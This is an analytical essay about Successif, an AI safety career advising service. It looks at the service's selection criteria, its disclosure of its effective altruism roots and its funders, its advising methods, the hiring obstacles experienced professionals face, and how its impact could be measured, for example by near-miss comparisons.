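In 2023 a reader asked what Successif meant by five years of experience. Successif replied that any five years of work counted, however varied, but that time spent on a PhD generally didn't. It made exceptions and considered each profile as a whole. It looked broadly for competence, motivation, "commitment to effective causes and existential risks prevention", and signs of traits like agency (acting without waiting to be told) and flexibility.

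None of this required applicants to call themselves effective altruists, although "effective causes" is the movement's language. The commitment criterion would probably have excluded the compliance officer, and an adviser who asked the engineer about his other applications might have excluded him too. The policy officer would have passed. Successif seems to have meant willingness to change careers by "flexibility", since it gave past career changes as a good sign. The list doesn't include willingness to change one's mind about what helps, the quality Koehler most wanted to protect.

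The undated advertisement for an application scorer suggests that Successif still considers competence and motivation. The scorer applies a weighted rubric, flags "dealbreakers" and recommends an advising track for each candidate. The scorer also has to judge whether an applicant's "background and motivation are a credible fit", and to look for potential as well as credentials. The advertisement doesn't list the rubric's dimensions or weights, so it is unclear whether Successif still scores applicants on their commitment to preventing existential risk.

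Successif also asks for consistency between scorers, which is sensible because people can mistake a familiar way of talking for real motivation. But it treats familiarity with discussions of global catastrophic risk as only a bonus for scorers, and a scorer without that background might be impressed by the compliance officer's five years on "AI risk".

It is hard to tell how selective the process is. In an undated EA Forum comment, someone speaking for Successif said it had expanded and was "currently admitting a high rate of applicants". In 2026, the organiser behind the LinkedIn post had the impression that Successif and similar services had limited capacity and specific intake criteria. Both could be right if demand grew faster than the number of advisers.

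Successif's other safeguard in 2023 was to withhold part of its jobs database from people with other motives. The full version included the skills and interview questions, the organisations where each role could matter most, and a way to assess a candidate's fitness. Successif had good reason to hold back the interview questions and the assessment method, since the engineer could use them to rehearse sounding committed. The case for withholding the roles and organisations is weaker, especially now that public job boards list many such vacancies. Withholding them does most harm to the people a neutral name is supposed to reach, capable outsiders who have no friends in the field to ask.

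Successif's July 2025 article *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, drawn from its 400 advising sessions, doesn't mention the database or repeat the reason for restricting it. It does offer to connect advisees with jobs through "opportunity matching", so some of the most useful information may still be available only to people Successif accepts. But it is no longer clear that the purpose is to keep out the wrong applicants.

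### What applicants should know

In the same article, Successif tells readers that it can't guarantee them a job, that its advisers aren't therapists, and that the work is about a potential catastrophe for humanity. It doesn't tell them who pays for the free advice or that the organisation began as EA Pathfinder. The invitation to the event that BlueDot Impact hosted disclosed less, since it mentioned neither catastrophic risk nor Successif's funders.

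All of this is public. Open Philanthropy (2024) has a page on its two-year grant, and *Career Advising* is on effective altruism's own website. But a professional considering leaving a secure job shouldn't have to search for it.

Applicants should know Successif's purpose and who funds it before they spend an evening on the form, because the funding could affect the advice. 80,000 Hours calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work, and the funder says in a job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, that it "jump-started" the field. So Coefficient Giving, which has paid for Successif's advisers, probably also funds many of the employers they recommend. The advice may still be excellent, but applicants would want to know this when deciding whether to trust it. It is more useful to them than the bare fact that Successif has ties to effective altruism.

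Most applicants could learn the history of the name on the first call, but some need to know it before they apply. A US government official applying in late 2026, for example, would be sending personal details to an organisation with roots in a movement that senior members of the administration have publicly attacked. Successif can't know in advance who these applicants are, so it would be safer to put the information beside the application form.

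The disclosure needn't be long. In the LinkedIn post, the organiser explained in one sentence that Coefficient Giving had funded their effective altruism work in San Francisco but not this project. Successif could say just as briefly that it began in 2022 as EA Pathfinder and that its funders have included Coefficient Giving. A few applicants might withdraw after reading this, but some of them would probably have found out anyway, after an adviser had spent weeks helping them.

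## Advising an experienced professional and checking the result

Suppose Successif accepts the hospital's operations director. Successif's advisees had averaged about two sessions each by July 2025, so she should expect to do most of the work herself. An adviser can comment on her applications, run mock interviews, introduce her to people and hold her to her plans. The adviser won't apply or network for her, or tell her what to do, and Successif doesn't promise her a job.

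### From strengths to applications

The adviser starts with what the hospital director is good at. In 2023 Successif said it based this step partly on ikigai, a Japanese word for a reason for living, which career coaches use to mean the overlap between what people love, what they do well, what they can earn money from and what the world needs. Successif also drew heavily on the "aptitudes" framework of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who advises people to build on skills they could become extremely good at instead of aiming for one particular job. The director's aptitude might be getting several hundred people to follow the same procedure, even on night shifts, which she could still use if her new employer changed its plans.

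Successif drew the more debatable conclusion from the framework that someone who hopes to audit AI systems for catastrophic dangers might do better to take an ordinary auditing job first and switch later. This makes sense if the person mainly lacks skill. But Successif also expected dangerous AI soon, and someone who spends two years on ordinary audits may switch too late or not at all.

Advisers also spend a lot of time on what Successif calls "giving permission". The idea comes from transactional analysis, Eric Berne's branch of psychology, according to which people absorb prohibitions such as "don't fail" in childhood and still obey them as adults. An adviser tells advisees that they may leave a corporate job or write to a researcher they admire. Successif found that a surprisingly high proportion of advisees just needed someone to say yes. If so, a short conversation can achieve a lot,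 though some of these people might have heard the same thing from a friend.

The next step is to work out which jobs are worth aiming for. Successif reads organisations' strategy documents, interviews people in the field and follows changes in law and technology to do this, according to its *Join our AI program*. The director may not need to search for long. In two surveys covered by 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, AI safety organisations said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer or chief of staff. Other moves are less obvious. Successif has advised an engineer who received an offer to work in communications, a digital designer who became a project director, and a school principal who received an offer to manage research at an AI governance think tank.

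The director would probably want to take some courses before applying anywhere. Successif warns that study can become "productive procrastination", because reading about AI is more comfortable than asking strangers for work. It advises people to learn only what their target jobs require and to spend more effort on a portfolio, which might include articles, freelance work or a replication of a published paper. One advisee volunteered for four organisations that had not advertised for help, giving one a two-hour workshop and another an hour a week for three months. This volunteering led to a seat on an advisory board.

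Writing can also help someone get hired. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that they find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety, because a CV shows little of what someone understands.

Then she has to meet people. One of Successif's advisees spoke to about 100 before a referral led to a suitable job, though others needed only a few conversations. Successif thinks meeting people works much better than sending out twenty applications, because a single post can attract hundreds of applicants, sometimes over a thousand. It tells people to expect rejection and to learn from it. One advisee set monthly targets of five declined applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages. Such targets are a good way to keep going, but applicants learn little from a rejection if the employer doesn't explain it.

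### The school principal

The principal on Successif's list very probably wrote *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background*, since the job offer matches. The writer had run a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years and logged more than 170 actions while trying to enter AI safety. About 40% of the effort went on applications and work tests. The rest was split equally among study, relationships, and small projects or free consulting.

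The think tank made its offer in June 2025, but both sides agreed that the job wouldn't suit the principal's life outside work. A month later the principal joined Successif as an adviser, referred by their own adviser there. The principal may be the advisee who volunteered for four organisations, because the skills and the advisory-board seat match too. If so, Successif's success stories come from fewer people than a reader would assume. The principal warns that people who succeed tend to credit their own strategy and overlook those who tried the same things and failed.

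Effective altruism played a large part in this transition. The principal met the future Successif adviser through an effective altruism conference in Berlin, where they ran a meetup together. The principal also did free consulting for the movement's German association. A neutral name on Successif's advertisements would have made little difference to someone already attending these events. The hospital director is in a different position, but she may well end up at effective altruism events too. 80,000 Hours' suggestions for where experienced managers can meet people in AI safety include Effective Altruism Global conferences and the movement's communities in London and Washington.

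### What stops experienced people

The director might do all of this well and still be unable to take a job because she has children at school and won't move. In August 2026, *Knowing when to invest in people, and how much (BC #17)* (gergo, 2026) used Successif as an example of well-judged support, on the grounds that the field most needs experienced hires. A Successif adviser replied that several senior operations jobs had recently opened in San Francisco and London, but a "strict unwillingness to relocate" meant the adviser could recommend fewer than 10% of their top advisees. The adviser added that some people can't get a visa, and others need an income within one to three months. Coaching can't remove these obstacles, but employers could remove some of them by offering remote work.

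Employers also drive people away by hiring badly. In September 2023 Successif described advisees who had faced unreasonable demands, poor communication and job offers withdrawn at the last minute, all at well-regarded organisations. It mostly blamed small organisations that rely on recent graduates with no experience of hiring. Experienced applicants are the most likely to recognise a badly run process and give up on it, so these organisations may be losing the people they need. Successif acknowledged it had few data points.

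Interviews published in 2026 support the complaint. The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One senior applicant had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven applicants had come to feel unable to keep trying, and seven wanted employers to give more useful feedback. Most of the applicants came to the interviewers through an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated than average. Employers also had reasons to be careful. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and another found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

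Many employers would also rather promote a junior colleague than hire an outsider. According to 80,000 Hours, they want senior staff who can stand in for the organisation's leaders, for example by drawing up a budget on the assumption that AI will transform the world within a few years. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience to get this kind of judgment. That preference is sensible for a chief operating officer, who helps to set strategy, but harder to justify for someone who will build the payroll or IT systems. 80,000 Hours says that employers usually ask for less knowledge of AI safety in such jobs.

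Employers don't always test for that judgment. In the 2026 interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really measured whether applicants had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. The hospital director might get one of these interviews through a neutral advertisement and then fail it. The employers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* had a fairer test. They wanted people who had engaged with AI risk seriously enough to explain why the work mattered "from their own perspective". She could do that without knowing anything about effective altruism, and an adviser could help her prepare.

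Another proposal from 2026 is for the field to recruit experienced people directly instead of waiting for them to apply. Its author points out that most training programmes ask established professionals to leave a job for a short fellowship, with no guarantee of work afterwards. Under the proposal, organisers would pick out people with strong records, invite them to a weekend workshop, offer grants to those who wanted to move into the field, and match them with co-founders or advisers. A workshop called Praxis has already tried the first step with champion debaters.

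One commenter doubted that newcomers could learn enough in a week of reading and a weekend of talks. The commenter also thought obstacles can be useful because they show who is committed, but accepted that family responsibilities stop some committed people. For a careers service, a demanding reading list is a partial test of commitment, while a requirement to move to San Francisco mostly shows who is free to move.

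### How many people a service adds

Careers services often report how many people they have placed. For example, De Santis (2026) reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the organisation's headhunting service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. This shows that employers find the service useful, but the field may not have gained 40 people. Some of them might have found similar jobs without help, and some employers might otherwise have hired somebody equally good.

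The first possibility is common because people usually look for career advice after they have become interested in a field. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how a recommended video about AI drew a freelance web designer's attention to the subject. An adviser who later found a job for someone like her could take credit for speeding up the move or improving the match, but not for the original decision.

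The second possibility depends on the supply of good candidates. A placement adds a lot if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty for a year, but if the employer had five strong finalists, the placement mainly changes which of them gets the job. 80,000 Hours has said that in 15 headhunting placements, the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate, but we still don't know from this how good the next-best candidate was.

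In its July 2025 account, Successif described individual successes but didn't say how many of its 200-odd advisees had found jobs. In a post two years earlier, it said it had interviewed 24 past advisees in depth and ran a regular anonymous survey. The post gave no overall results, only a preliminary finding that a workshop for women had helped them describe their achievements to employers. One reader who had worked with management coaching warned that people often feel coaching has improved them a lot when they aren't demonstrably better at their jobs.

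A placement rate would still not be enough to compare an effective altruism route with a neutral one. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a case where people from effective altruism are easier to place, partly because they already know the field and its employers, so many of them would have found jobs without advice.

| Invented example | Effective altruism route | Neutral route |
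|---|---|---|
| People advised | 100 | 100 |
| People placed | 20 | 10 |
| Would have got there anyway | 16 | 4 |
| People added | 4 | 6 |
| Left if employers would have filled half the posts equally well | 2 | 3 |
| Share still in the work after two years | 90% | 60% |
| Added people still in the work | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The effective altruism route places twice as many people as the neutral route. After we subtract the people who would have got there anyway, the neutral route leads by six people to four. But a larger share of its recruits leave, so both routes end up with 1.8 people. Small changes to these numbers break the tie. If 14 of the 20 people placed through effective altruism would have got there anyway, instead of 16, that route would end up with 2.7 people and the neutral route would still have 1.8.

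Placement rates therefore can't show whether a neutral name widens the field or dilutes it. Retention helps, but it is only a rough guide to commitment and doesn't measure judgment. It is also harder to track. As *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out, placements are easy to count, but it takes longer to find out that someone was in the wrong job or burned out.

### Comparing people just accepted with people just rejected

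Other programmes have published little that would help in checking the result of such advice. In 2026 an evaluation specialist examined what 17 AI safety talent programmes, not including Successif, had published about their results. None had published a comparison with similar people who hadn't taken part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes that mentioned what would have happened without them had relied on asking participants. BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates.

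MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, was one of the more open programmes. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those who answered "possibly" may have had a lot of doubt, and people who are grateful to a programme may overrate its influence. The specialist was more struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, because people that determined might well have entered the field without MATS.

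The specialist proposed a near-miss comparison between people a programme only just accepted and people it only just rejected. Many programmes score their applications, and small differences in score near the cutoff are partly luck, so the two groups should be similar. A programme would take an old round of applications, find out how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, and attribute the difference to its help. It could find most of this information on LinkedIn without a survey, but it would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

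The near-miss comparison measures a programme's effect only on borderline applicants. One commenter who had worked with a similar programme said that its three best participants often had more impact than all the others together. The specialist replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and the comparison can't show which matters more. Rejected applicants may also join a rival programme, which would make the first programme look less useful than it was.

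A representative of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety sooner, and that some of them would have entered anyway. Its funder had studied its effects in detail but hadn't published the results. When another commenter suggested choosing among the best applicants by lottery, the representative objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own researchers, and that a weaker group would be a significant loss when advanced AI may be only a few years away.

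These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to a near-miss comparison, which uses decisions a programme has already made. The specialist added that the same comparison could measure speed by recording how long each group took to find a first job. Another training programme, ML4Good, published an impact assessment after reading the audit and said it aimed to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

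Career advisers have used lotteries to test their services before. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, published the results of two randomised trials in 2021. It offered an advising call of about an hour to 68 of 134 applicants in one trial, and a nine-week online course to 161 of 321 in the other. It surveyed everyone six months after they applied. The share who said they had found a new role in which they could do more for animals was about ten percentage points higher among people offered a call than among those turned away. The course seemed to change people's career plans, but neither service clearly changed their attitudes.

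Many people didn't answer the second survey, and more of them dropped out of the control groups than out of the groups offered help, so the remaining people were no longer a fair comparison. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. Those results looked promising too, but it checked the jobs only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is probably too soon for many career changes. The trials are mildly encouraging about career advice in general, but they are weaker evidence about Successif, whose advisees are more experienced and are trying to enter a different field.

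Successif could run a near-miss comparison if it has kept its scorers' ratings, but it would need many more people than it had advised by 2025. In the invented example, advice on the neutral route raises the share of people who get jobs from 4% to 10%. A study would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. On the effective altruism route, where the share rises from 16% to 20%, it would need more than 1,400 in each group. If Successif accepts most applicants, as it once suggested, it will also have few near misses to follow. It could pool its data with similar services, as the specialist recommended for small programmes. To learn whether the name matters, as well as whether the advice works, the services would also have to record whether the message that first attracted each applicant mentioned effective altruism.
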